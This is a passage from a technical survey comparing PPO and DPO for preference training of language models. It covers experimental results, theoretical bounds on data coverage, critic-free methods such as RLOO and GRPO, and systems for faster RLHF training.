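The fastest version of PPO scored 61.1, barely above DPO's 61.0, and it still needed a reward model. On this dataset, PPO's advantage nearly disappears when it has about as much time as DPO. The 60-hour run is meant to repeat the set-up that scored 62.2 in the main comparison, but it scored half a point less. If that gap is due to chance, a lead of 0.7 points on any one dataset is weak evidence, although PPO's lead on all five is harder to attribute to chance.

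The best result with the 13-billion-parameter policy came from PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which scored 62.8. Most of the improvement was in school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. PPO can also use prompts that have no labelled answers. With the 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the training set of that mathematics test, accuracy reached 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model. DPO can't use such prompts until someone makes preference pairs for them.

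### Dialogue, safety and code

Xu and colleagues found larger gaps than the Ai2 team, especially in programming. They trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's conversations, and human judges preferred PPO's answers in 45% of comparisons and DPO's in 29%, with the rest tied. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's lead was smaller, 42 to 30 on 100 queries, and could be due to chance.

PPO used more computing in this comparison, since it trained for five passes and DPO for two. If PPO wrote one answer per prompt in each pass, it used $110N$ FLOPs per token against DPO's $32N$, or 3.4 times as much, excluding the reward model. The result shows that PPO can produce a better dialogue model from these pairs, but not that it would do so with the same amount of computing as DPO.

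The safety experiment shows how strongly DPO depends on the match between the model and its data. The base model was Llama 2 7B after SFT on general instructions, and the preference data came from SafeRLHF, which labels helpfulness and safety separately. Rows marked "also" keep the change in the row above.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
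| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also without pairs in which both answers are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also without pairs in which both answers are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| PPO from the general SFT model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after further SFT on the safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Further SFT, which brings the model closer to the answers in the dataset, raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points. PPO had already reached 99.5% without it. In their final benchmark, Xu and colleagues compare PPO with the DPO model that scored 95.8% and conclude that PPO's answers are more helpful. But that DPO model had lost 5.3 points of helpfulness when the team removed the pairs with two safe answers, while PPO was trained on the full dataset. The DPO version that kept those pairs was more helpful than PPO started from the general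 SFT model, though much less safe.

For programming, the team used Code Llama models on two sets of contest problems, APPS and CodeContests. APPS scores are the share of problems solved within five attempts. For CodeContests, the model writes 1,000 programs, and ten that pass the public tests are then run on hidden tests. "Repeated DPO" uses pairs of the model's own answers, labelled by running the programs.

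| Code Llama 34B | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO on stored pairs | – | – | 0.0% |
| Repeated DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

After one pass over the stored pairs, the DPO model wrote mostly meaningless fragments of code. PPO trained for 16 passes, so the two methods again used very different amounts of computing. But DPO had only one pass because its performance was already getting worse, so more training would not have helped.

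These programming results are weaker evidence about RLHF than the dialogue results. PPO received a reward of 10 for each program that passed every test and 0 otherwise, so every new program provided accurate new information. In ordinary RLHF, the scores come from a reward model whose information comes only from the preference pairs. Tang and colleagues point out that an advantage for online training is expected when the true reward is available but surprising when both methods learn from the same pairs.

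### Does data coverage explain the gap?

Song and colleagues' proofs, by which DPO needs wider data coverage than online RLHF, also limit how much each method can lose. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which a policy can raise the probability of any answer above the reference model's. If the implicit reward has an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's answers, DPO falls short of the best possible objective by at most an amount proportional to

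$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

Online RLHF has a bound of the same form, but its $C$ only has to account for policies whose KL divergence is at most $2R/\beta$, where the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$.

That limit is loose at common settings: with scores between −5 and 5 and $\beta = 0.1$, it is 100. A policy that always gave one answer with a reference log-probability of −42 would have a KL divergence of 42, which is within the limit. RLHF's bound must therefore cover this policy, which makes $C$ at least $e^{42}$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ can grow exponentially. The proofs show that the methods differ in principle, but not how large the difference will be in an ordinary training run.

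They also tested the argument with HyPO, a hybrid that adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty on answers the policy generates during training. Nobody scores these answers, so any benefit must come from keeping the policy close to the reference model on the policy's own text. They trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries with LoRA, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with reference summaries.

| Model | Method | GPT-4 win rate | KL divergence |
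|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO and stayed closer to the reference model, so part of what DPO loses by not sampling is control over the model's new answers. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that their theory doesn't explain every benefit of online training. They describe HyPO as keeping DPO's efficiency. This is fair for memory but less so for arithmetic, because one new answer per pair adds $10N$ to DPO's $16N$. Decoding that answer also adds time.

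Tang and colleagues tested coverage another way. They saved every pair that the policy had learned from in an online run, then trained a new policy offline on the same pairs in random order. This barely improved on ordinary offline training, except with Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. When they kept the original order, offline training reproduced the online run because every update was the same. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm, which suggests that the answers need to be close to the current policy's own but not exactly up to date.

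This is good evidence that a wider choice of answers doesn't close the gap by itself, at least for small models trained with IPO. For a model with 11 billion parameters, the shuffled data closed much more of the gap on two of the three tasks tested. The data also mattered more when the loss was plain SFT on the better of two answers, where offline training on the shuffled pairs matched online training. The experiment doesn't refute Song and colleagues, because their argument also relies on a penalty measured on the policy's current answers, which shuffled data can't supply.

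Ordinary offline training improved only slowly as the policy got larger. Tang and colleagues compare each result with the best online policy of the same size, so the trend doesn't show whether a larger offline model would beat a smaller online one using the same amount of computing.

### Better answers or closer ones?

Another possible explanation is that the stored answers are poor. Tang and colleagues replaced them with pairs written by the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and labelled them with the large preference model. Offline training on these pairs only slightly improved the SFT model it started from. The results were better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model.

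The loss in DPO and IPO depends on the difference between two answers rather than on imitating the good one, and a difference between two texts that the model would hardly ever write has little bearing on what it does write. Xu and colleagues' results on APPS fit this account. A 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO solved 12.8% of problems when training started from an SFT model close to the pairs, but only 0.24% when it started from the pretrained model. With PPO, the corresponding figures were 15.1% and 13.8%.

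The Ai2 team also found that the strength of the models that wrote the answers made little difference. They split UltraFeedback into three groups by the quality of those models and trained with DPO on 10,000 pairs from each group. The average score was 57.3 for the strongest group, 58.1 for the middle group and 57.5 for the weakest.

The choice of dataset mattered much more than the choice between PPO and DPO. Across four datasets cut to the same size, DPO's scores ranged from 56.7 when trained on StackExchange to 61.0 when trained on UltraFeedback. This 4.3-point gap is six times PPO's average lead over DPO. DPO with UltraFeedback also beat PPO with any of the other datasets. Data quality therefore better explains why one trained model beats another than why online training beats offline training on the same data.

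### Is judging an answer easier than writing one?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from a puzzle. A reward model is trained only on the preference pairs, and sampling from the policy adds no information about what people want. Using a reward model can therefore only lose information, so training the policy directly on the pairs should work at least as well.

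They prove that the two routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, no matter how few pairs there are or how poorly they cover the possible answers. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions. In the three-answer example, suppose 73% of people prefer the medium answer to the short one. DPO then settles at $\theta = 1$. A reward model that can only give scores in proportion to length learns scores of 0, 1 and 2, and PPO with those scores also settles at $\theta = 1$.

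Swamy and colleagues suggest that real training differs because judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. To tell whether a summary mentions the main point of a post, a model needs to find that point in the post and look for it in the summary. To write the summary, it must also choose every word. A simple rule for judging can be learned from fewer preference pairs, and reinforcement learning then searches only among the policies that are best under some simple rule. DPO has to use the same pairs to pick a policy from a much larger set. In this account, fresh samples are just a convenient way to train a policy to write answers that the learned rule rates highly.

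Swamy and colleagues train Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss both online and offline. This rules out the optimiser as the cause of any difference in results, although the online runs still need more computing because they have to generate and score answers. They report evidence that several rival explanations, including better control of the KL divergence, do not fully account for the difference, and claim only that their own explanation has the least evidence against it. Because the Pythia models date from 2023, the paper adds more to the theory than to the evidence about current models.

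Tang and colleagues' measurements support the first half of this account. Their preference models reached 70 to 90% accuracy on the training pairs, while offline policies of the same size, classifying by their implicit rewards, peaked at about 70%. The comparison slightly favours the preference models because they process both answers together, while a policy scores each one separately. Among the policies, higher classification accuracy didn't go with better generated answers. Online policies picked the preferred answer in the dataset less than half the time, yet they generated better answers than the offline policies.

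If online training works by turning a good reward model into a good policy, a much better reward model should produce a better policy, but in Ai2's experiments it did not. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a larger mixture of data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8. The score of the policy trained with it fell slightly, from 62.2 to 61.6. RewardBench may not measure the judgements that matter during training, but in that case it is hard to tell in advance which reward model will produce the better policy.

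### The case for staying offline

PPO's results depend heavily on how well a team runs it. Xu and colleagues began with a version that used batches of 64 and did not normalise the advantages (rescale them to a standard range within each batch). With the 34-billion-parameter model, it solved 18.0% of introductory APPS problems, compared with 38.6% for the SFT model. Normalising the advantages raised PPO's score to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model during training raised it to 44.4%. A team that stopped at the first version would have done better with repeated DPO, which solved 34.2%, and better still by skipping preference training. This risk depends on the task, since the same untuned PPO already beat DPO in dialogue.

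The Ai2 team was experienced with PPO, but one of its PPO runs still scored below the SFT model. With Llama 3 8B and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO scored 65.8, compared with 64.1 for DPO. When the team added more mathematics and coding prompts, the PPO score fell to 58.9, compared with 61.3 for the SFT model.

Poor tuning can hurt DPO in these comparisons as well. Xu and colleagues fixed its learning rate at $10^{-6}$, tuned the batch size, and tried $\beta$ only between 0.05 and 0.2. The Ai2 team found that half that learning rate and $\beta = 0.01$ worked best for their model. Nobody knows how much of the gap in dialogue or code such settings would have closed, though poor tuning seems unlikely to explain a pass rate of zero.

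PPO does not always outperform SFT. With Code Llama 7B, the PPO-trained model solved 29.4% of introductory APPS problems, while the model trained with SFT alone solved 30.0%. PPO did better only with the larger models.

A team with a fixed budget can also use it to improve the preference pairs instead of sampling during training. UltraFeedback labels each answer with an overall score and with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. When the Ai2 team chose the preferred answers by the average of the separate scores rather than the overall score, DPO's result rose from 60.3 to 61.0. The 0.7-point gain equals PPO's average lead over DPO and required no extra computing in training.

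## How cheaply can a model train on fresh samples?

A team can train on fresh samples with less memory or GPU time than PPO usually needs by dropping the critic, generating new answers less often, or running the same algorithm on better software. When all four models are the same size, dropping the critic removes 44% of the memory for model data and 36% of the arithmetic. Sampling less often mainly cuts the time that GPUs spend waiting for long answers. Better software has made training steps 1.1 to 4.5 times as fast, depending largely on which older system it is compared with.

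### Baselines without a critic

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to supply the baseline that it subtracts from each reward. Other baselines work too, as long as they don't depend on the answer they apply to, so the scores of other answers to the same prompt can replace the critic.

ReMax, which Ziniu Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, generates two answers to each prompt. The policy samples one in the usual way and writes the other greedily, always taking the most probable next token. The greedy answer's score is the baseline:

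$$A = R(x,y) - R(x,y_{\text{greedy}}).$$

Only the sampled answer goes into the update.

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) builds on REINFORCE, the most basic policy-gradient method, and treats a whole answer as a single action. The policy samples $k$ answers, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others. In the form that *Aligning to What?* (2025) gives, the advantage is

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j,$$

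where $R_i$ is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this is an unbiased estimate of the true advantage.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the average score of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}.$$

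Every token of answer $i$ gets this advantage, and the rest of the clipped loss is the same as PPO's. Lambert also notes that, unlike PPO, GRPO normally adds the KL term to the loss instead of deducting it from the reward.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to one prompt, and the reward model scores them 3, 2, 0 and −1. The greedy answer scores 1.5. The table below shows the advantages, ignoring the KL penalty. The ReMax column shows the advantage each answer would get if it were the one sampled.

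| Answer | Score | ReMax | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 1.26 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.63 |
| C | 0 | −1.5 | −1.33 | −0.63 |
| D | −1 | −2.5 | −2.67 | −1.26 |

For answer A, RLOO subtracts the average of the other three scores from A's score, which gives 3 − 0.33 = 2.67. GRPO subtracts the group average of 1 and divides by the standard deviation of 1.58, which gives 2/1.58 = 1.26.

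RLOO and GRPO differ here only in scale. RLOO's advantage equals $\frac{k}{k-1}$ times the distance from the group average, which is 4/3 of that distance with four answers, while GRPO divides the same distance by the standard deviation. If the four answers had scored 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8, RLOO's advantages would be a tenth as large, but GRPO's would be the same as before. GRPO therefore changes the model just as strongly on a prompt whose answers barely differ in score, where the reward model's ranking is probably least reliable.

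Each of these baselines stays constant throughout an answer. If answer C opens well and then makes one wrong step, RLOO applies the same negative advantage to every token, including those in the good opening. A good critic's predicted reward would drop at the wrong step, so the negative advantage would fall there. Without a critic, the opening's probability recovers only through other samples in which it leads to a better answer.

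### What dropping the critic saves

With 7 billion parameters per model, dropping the critic reduces the model data from 252 to 140 GB, only 14 GB more than DPO needs. With stage 2 sharding over eight GPUs, the reduction is from 80.5 to 54.3 GB per GPU. RLOO uses three models, one fewer than PPO. *Aligning to What?* puts the saving at two, but it also lists the policy, reference and reward models as still necessary for RLOO.

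The computation falls from $22N$ to $14N$ FLOPs per token. ReMax must also generate and score the greedy answer, which raises its total to $18N$ for each token it trains on.

These savings are for a critic as large as the policy, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes as typical. Dropping a relatively smaller critic saves less. Mei and colleagues timed PPO on H100s, with every model split over the GPUs in the same way and the operations run in sequence. With a policy and a critic of 7 billion parameters each, the critic's two operations took 31 of the 123 seconds in an iteration, or 25%. With a 70-billion-parameter policy and the same critic, they took 48 of 547 seconds, or 9%. InstructGPT's critic was even smaller relative to its policy, and by the FLOP count, dropping it would have saved about 2%.

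RLOO and GRPO need several answers to each prompt, and GRPO runs often use many more than PPO runs do, according to Lambert. Eight answers at $14N$ per token come to $112N$ for a prompt, five times as much as PPO needs for one answer. But a team doesn't have to generate more answers in total. A batch of 512 answers can cover 512 prompts with one answer each or 64 prompts with eight. The second choice keeps the whole saving in compute but includes fewer prompts in each batch. PPO runs sometimes generate several answers per prompt too. Li and colleagues generated eight answers to each of 128 prompts while training a critic, and such a run could drop the critic without generating more answers.

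Larger groups also use the GPUs more efficiently during decoding, because each read of the weights serves more answers. Mei and colleagues observed this with GRPO, where sampling eight answers per prompt made the batch eight times larger and the work much less dependent on memory speed.

### Do models train as well without one?

*Back to Basics* (2024) makes the strongest claim for critic-free training on human preferences. Plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate on every combination of dataset and starting model it tested, and RLOO outperformed PPO, DPO and RAFT throughout. The paper attributes these results to PPO being more complicated than a pretrained language model requires. PPO's designers developed it for robots and games in which the policy starts out acting at random. A language model that has been through SFT already writes sensible answers, so a critic has less noise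 to remove.

RAFT and RLOO both generate several answers per prompt. RAFT trains only on the best one, while RLOO also learns from the bad ones by making them less probable. *Back to Basics* reports that RLOO makes better use of its samples than RAFT and is less sensitive to noisy rewards and to the weight of the KL penalty.

The comparison with PPO calls for more caution because PPO's results depend heavily on tuning, as the Code Llama experiments showed. A 3% lead over one team's PPO could easily disappear against another team's, though tuning would be less likely to explain a 20% lead. The results are good evidence that preference training can work without a critic, but weaker evidence that a critic harms training.

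Besta and colleagues still regard PPO as an important option because its trained baseline makes updates less noisy and assigns credit to individual tokens more accurately than GRPO does. Li and colleagues add that unstable training comes from large, repeated policy updates, not from the critic. Their answers contained thousands of tokens of mathematical reasoning, where assigning credit to individual tokens probably matters more than in a 50-token summary.

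### DPO on fresh pairs

DPO's loss doesn't require a stored dataset. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024 to make the pairs during training:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each prompt in the batch.
2. A large language model judges which answer is better.
3. The program takes one DPO step on these pairs and returns to step 1 with the updated policy.

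*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) classifies this as online DPO, whereas offline DPO uses a fixed dataset. A reward model can provide the judgments instead, as the small preference model did in Tang and colleagues' online runs.

Online DPO has no critic, and its loss doesn't use the old probabilities that PPO's clipping needs. That leaves generation, scoring, the reference model and the policy update, for a total of $12N$ per token. The table extends the earlier budget for 7-billion-parameter models to show the GPU-hours for training on 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, under the same assumptions.

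| Method | Model data | FLOPs per trained token | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 252 GB | $22N$ | 31.6 |
| ReMax | 140 GB | $18N$ | 30.8 |
| RLOO or GRPO | 140 GB | $14N$ | 21.6 |
| Online DPO with a reward model | 140 GB | $12N$ | 19.2 |
| DPO on existing pairs | 126 GB | $8N$ | 10.0 |

ReMax saves as much memory as the other critic-free methods but hardly any time, because decoding the greedy answers takes almost as long as running and updating a critic would. In this budget, online DPO takes exactly as long as offline DPO when the team has to generate its own pairs, because both perform the same operations in a different order. The two differ in how often the GPUs have to wait for the longest answer, which the budget leaves out.

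With two answers per prompt, RLOO and online DPO are closely related. RLOO's update is then

$$\frac{R_1 - R_2}{2}\;\nabla_\theta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2|x)},$$

and the DPO gradient contains the same log-ratio of the two answers. Both methods move the policy towards the better answer and away from the worse one. RLOO weights the move by the difference between the rewards. DPO weights it by how strongly the policy's implicit reward still disagrees with the label, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one.

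### Sampling less often

Online DPO generates new pairs for every update. A team can instead generate pairs for a whole set of prompts at once, train on them with ordinary DPO, and then start another round with the trained model.

*Just Say What You Want* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes three such rounds with two versions of Mistral 7B. In each round, the policy generates new pairs, DPO trains on them, and the result becomes both the next policy and the next reference model. Unusually, nobody judges the answers. The program prompts the policy for an answer worth 10 out of 10 and labels it as chosen, then prompts it for a lower-scoring one and labels that as rejected. The lower score is 3 in the first round, 5 in the second and 9 in the third, so the two answers in each pair become harder to tell apart.

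The team first had the model grade its own answers to about 60,000 prompts, but Mistral 7B gave roughly 80% of them a 4 out of 5, which left few usable pairs. Asking for good and bad answers directly removed the judge's computing, which would reduce the budget above from 19.2 GPU-hours to 16.7. Their best model reached a win rate of 34.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which adjusts for answer length. The method relies on the model writing worse answers when asked to. The paper's proof assumes that it does, but this assumption is weakest in the last round, when an answer requested as a 9 has to be worse than one requested as a 10.

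Replacing the reference model after each round also weakens the KL penalty. If every round used the same reward $r$ and found the best policy exactly, each would multiply the previous policy's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. After $M$ rounds the policy would be

$$\pi_M(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{M r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is the best policy for a single run with $\beta/M$. Three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ thus allow as much movement away from the original model as one run at 0.033. A team that compares three rounds with one should check how much of the improvement comes from the fresh answers and how much from this looser limit.

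Semi-online training lies between online DPO and training in rounds. The program copies the current weights to the text generator only every $s$ updates, and in between it trains the model on answers from the older copy. The method is fully online when $s = 1$ and offline when $s$ is so large that the copy never happens.

A longer interval doesn't change the arithmetic per answer, but it can greatly reduce waiting. The earlier batch of 64 answers, 63 with 1,000 tokens and one with 8,000, takes 72 seconds to generate on one A100, and four such batches in succession take 290 seconds. If the policy stays fixed for four updates, the GPU can generate all 256 answers in one run, starting the next prompt whenever an answer finishes. With the four long answers started first, this takes about 123 seconds, or 31 per batch. The GPU waits for the longest answers to finish once instead of four times,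 and it generates four of them during that wait instead of one. The system can also load the reward model into GPU memory only when it scores a new set of answers, as in RAFT.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin and colleagues tested different intervals on mathematics problems with checkable answers and on open-ended instructions. Semi-online DPO did about as well as fully online DPO and GRPO, and all three did much better than offline DPO. This fits the replay experiment by Tang and colleagues, in which slightly outdated pairs did no harm.

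Fully fresh answers therefore seem unnecessary, at least with DPO-style losses, and most of the drop in quality comes at some longer interval between rounds of sampling. The safe number of updates per round need not be the same in every run. Answers become stale as the policy moves away from the version that wrote them, so doubling the learning rate could do as much harm as doubling the interval. Sampling only once per round may already be too infrequent for some tasks. On CodeContests, for instance, repeated DPO did far worse than PPO.

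### Moving the weights between operations

Several open-source systems speed up PPO by using separate software or a different arrangement of the weights for generation. DeepSpeed-Chat rearranges the policy's weights before generating and puts them back before training. OpenRLHF reserves a group of GPUs for vLLM, a program for fast generation. HybridFlow, released as veRL, can run generation and training on the same GPUs or on separate ones.

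Mei and colleagues' ReaL goes further and lets every one of PPO's six operations have its own GPUs and its own way of dividing the model. There are three basic ways to divide the work:

- Data parallelism gives each group of GPUs a full copy of the model and different texts to process.
- Tensor parallelism splits every layer over several GPUs, which have to combine their results at each layer.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a few whole layers and passes the intermediate results along.

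No single way of dividing a model across GPUs suits every operation. Decoding takes many small steps, and passing each one through a pipeline wastes time. A training pass processes many tokens at once, so a pipeline can stay full if the program feeds it the batch in small portions, and the GPUs then exchange less data than with tensor parallelism. Most earlier systems used one fixed layout per model, so the policy had to decode and train in the same layout.

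ReaL moves the weights between GPUs from one operation to the next. To find a good plan before training starts, it measures how long single layers take and uses those times to estimate how long whole plans would take. With 64 GPUs there are more than $10^{16}$ possible plans, so it uses a random search that favours faster ones. The estimates were within 25% of the real times, and the search found much faster plans within minutes.

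The table gives the seconds per iteration on 16 H100s when the policy and the critic have 7 billion parameters each. In the first column, every model has the same layout across all 16 GPUs.

| Operation | Same layout throughout | ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | 44.2 | 16.3 |
| Run the reward model | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Run the reference model | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Run the critic | 6.8 | 4.7 |
| Update the policy | 24.7 | 26.6 |
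| Update the critic | 24.3 | 28.1 |
| Whole iteration | 122.6 | 64.0 |

ReaL's plan trains the policy on eight GPUs and the critic on the other eight at the same time. Each update takes slightly longer, but both finish in 28 seconds instead of 49. Generation time falls by almost two thirds, mainly because the plan splits the policy into fewer pieces and runs more copies of it.

CUDA graphs, an ordinary software feature, also make generation much faster. For each token, the CPU has to launch hundreds of small operations on the GPU. CUDA graphs record this sequence once and replay it. Without them, generation took 34.5 seconds in ReaL's plan and 104.6 seconds in the uniform one, in both cases more than twice as long as with them.

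ReaL processed up to 3.58 times as much data per second as the open-source systems in the test (DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF, veRL and Nvidia's NeMo-Aligner). Its average gain over its own uniform layout was 54%, rising to 81% with texts of 8,192 tokens. ReaL also sped up DPO, GRPO and ReMax, by 87% on average with a 70-billion-parameter policy. ReMax gained most because it can generate its sampled and greedy answers at the same time on different GPUs.

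These experiments used random data, and every answer ran to the maximum length. The comparison is therefore a fair test of layouts, but it leaves out the time spent waiting for a few long answers to finish. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that their time estimates may fail when answer lengths vary a lot during training.

### Overlapping the stages

OPPO, by Yan and colleagues, deals with uneven lengths directly. It changes the PPO loop in two places.

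Within an iteration, the reward model starts processing answers before the policy has finished generating them. While the policy generates one chunk of a few hundred tokens, the reward model processes the previous one and stores the result in its own KV cache, so only the final chunk remains when the answer ends. The reward is unchanged because the reward model still scores the complete answer. Chunks of around 500 tokens worked best. Much smaller ones made the GPUs switch between models too often, and chunks of several thousand left little work to overlap.

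With a batch size of $B$, OPPO generates $B + \Delta$ answers at once, where $\Delta$ is a small surplus. It updates the policy as soon as $B$ answers have finished and carries the rest over to the next iteration. The updated policy continues these unfinished answers, so no partial work is lost. An answer that spans an update comes partly from an older policy, but the lag was small in the reported run: 78% of answers finished in the iteration in which they started, 20% one iteration later, and about 1% after more than that.

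The program adjusts $\Delta$ during training. The paper's formula raises $\Delta$ while the reward is improving, but its pseudocode lowers it.

Yan and colleagues measured how long training took to reach a given reward on Stack Exchange questions. The baseline was TRL, a widely used open-source library.

| Minutes to the same reward | 7-billion-parameter policy | 3-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
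| TRL | 4,200 | 13,000 |
| Early scoring only | 3,500 | 10,000 |
| Carrying answers over only | 2,700 | 6,300 |
| Both | 2,300 | 5,200 |

Carrying answers over saves more time than early scoring, which can save only a small part of each iteration. The resulting models scored about the same as those trained with TRL, with the average across five benchmarks differing by 0.5 points for the smaller model and 0.02 for the larger.

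TRL is a slow baseline, though. On two machines with four A100s each, OPPO's iterations were 4.5 times as fast as TRL's. In a separate comparison with faster systems, an iteration took 100 seconds with OPPO, 110 with AReaL, a system for asynchronous training, and 120 to 125 with veRL. A team already using AReaL or veRL would therefore gain between 10% and 26% in speed by switching to OPPO, far less than the headline speedup of up to 2.8 times.

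### Drafting tokens with a small model

Speculative decoding can add more than one token to an answer each time the policy's weights are read. A small, fast model, called the drafter, proposes several next tokens. The policy checks them all in one forward pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. The acceptance rule ensures that the finished text follows the policy's own probabilities, so a poor drafter slows generation but doesn't change the distribution of the training samples.

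RLHFSpec, by Wang and colleagues, adapts this to PPO. The gain from drafting $n$ tokens is

$$\text{speedup}(n) = \frac{a(n)\;t_{\text{ordinary}}}{t_{\text{draft}}(n)},$$

where $a(n)$ is the average number of accepted tokens, $t_{\text{ordinary}}$ the time for an ordinary decoding step, and $t_{\text{draft}}(n)$ the time to draft and check $n$ tokens. Suppose an ordinary step takes 15 ms and the policy accepts three tokens on average. If drafting and checking take 20 ms, decoding is 2.25 times as fast. If they take 50 ms, it is slower than without a drafter.

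The outcome depends on how many answers are still being generated. With only a few, the GPU's arithmetic units are mostly idle and checking extra tokens adds almost no time, but a full batch leaves much less spare capacity. RLHFSpec therefore picks the number of drafted tokens at every step. It predicts $a(n)$ from the drafter's own confidence and $t_{\text{draft}}(n)$ from the current workload, then chooses the number with the best ratio. It also moves answers from busy copies of the policy to idle ones, transferring the answers' KV caches while decoding continues.

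Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on eight L40S GPUs, with answers of up to 2,048 tokens. Speculative decoding with a fixed number of drafted tokens made generation only 1.18 times as fast as ordinary decoding. Choosing the number at each step raised the speedup to 1.95 times, and moving answers between copies of the model raised it to 2.32 times. Adapting to the workload therefore contributed more than speculative decoding itself.

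RLHFSpec, which is built on veRL, generated samples 2.10 times as fast as veRL on average with chat prompts and 2.17 times as fast with school mathematics. Whole iterations were only 1.47 and 1.42 times as fast, because faster generation doesn't speed up scoring or updates. These figures would fit if generation took about 61% and 55% of veRL's time in the two tests. The whole run was up to three times as fast as OpenRLHF's, but much of that difference came from OpenRLHF's slow updates. OpenRLHF kept more model data in GPU memory, so it had to train in smaller portions.

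A drafter that imitates the starting policy will probably become less accurate as training changes the policy. The answers would remain valid, but the speed-up would shrink unless someone retrains the drafter too.

The next table puts the measured gains side by side.

| System | Compared with | What the figure measures | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReaL | Four open-source systems | Data processed per second, fixed lengths | up to 3.58 |
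| ReaL | Its own uniform layout | Data processed per second, fixed lengths | 1.54 on average |
| OPPO | TRL | Time to a given reward | 1.8–2.8 |
| OPPO | veRL and AReaL | Time per iteration | 1.10–1.26 |
| RLHFSpec | veRL | Time for generation | 2.10–2.17 |
| RLHFSpec | veRL | Time for the whole iteration | 1.42–1.47 |

We can't multiply these figures together to predict a combined system's performance, because OPPO and RLHFSpec both recover the same time, which GPUs lose while the last few answers finish.

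### Generating and training at the same time

Asynchronous training removes the wait between generation and training. One group of GPUs generates answers continuously while another trains on the finished ones and periodically sends back new weights. Besta and colleagues describe this as separating generation from learning with a limit on staleness, which is how many updates behind the current policy the model that generated an answer was.

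Asynchronous training reduces the time GPUs sit idle. Splitting them into two groups doesn't reduce the work, so if both stages ran as efficiently on their own share of the GPUs as on all of them, a batch would take just as long as when the stages alternate. In the example with one long answer in each batch of 64, a generator that always has more prompts to start on takes about 24 seconds per batch, compared with 31 if it stops after every fourth batch and 72 if it stops after every one. Each group can also keep the layout that suits its task, though this requires an extra copy of the policy's weights.

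The drawback is that the policy learns from answers that a slightly older version wrote. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes replayed answers from earlier policies as off-policy data, along with text from other models. PPO can correct for small differences between the two versions, but as the gap widens, more tokens start outside the range that the clipped loss allows and contribute nothing to the update.

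In *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), Noukhovitch and colleagues argued for training on answers generated by a slightly older version of the model. They trained a chatbot from Llama 3.1 8B about 40% faster than by alternating between generation and training, with the same final quality. Among the losses they tested, online DPO was the most robust to older answers, and larger policies were more robust than small ones.

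Yan and colleagues report the opposite result with PPO. When answers could be five updates old, the reward rose more slowly with each step, and the finished model was worse. Their evidence is a single comparison, and they were promoting a rival to asynchronous training. Still, a slower rise per step matters because it can cancel out the time that asynchronous training saves. If each step takes 30% less time but the run needs 43% more steps, training takes about as long as before.

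The two findings are compatible because they involve different amounts of staleness. Noukhovitch and colleagues' main design trains on answers that are one update old, and OPPO delays about a fifth of its answers by one iteration without a measurable loss. Both results suggest that a delay of one update is safe, while Yan and colleagues' comparison suggests that five can be too many for PPO. Semi-online DPO seems to tolerate longer intervals, which agrees with the finding that online DPO is the most robust to older answers.

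### What remains to pay for

Every approach in the table still generates the answers and trains the policy on them. The approaches differ in which of PPO's other computing demands they remove and what they add.

| Approach | Cost it removes | Cost it keeps or adds |
|---|---|---|
| ReMax | The critic's memory and arithmetic | Keeps the reward model; adds a greedy answer to every prompt |
| RLOO, GRPO | The critic's memory and arithmetic | Keep the reward model; need several answers per prompt |
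| Online DPO | The critic and the pass for old probabilities | Keeps the reference model; needs a judge or reward model for every batch |
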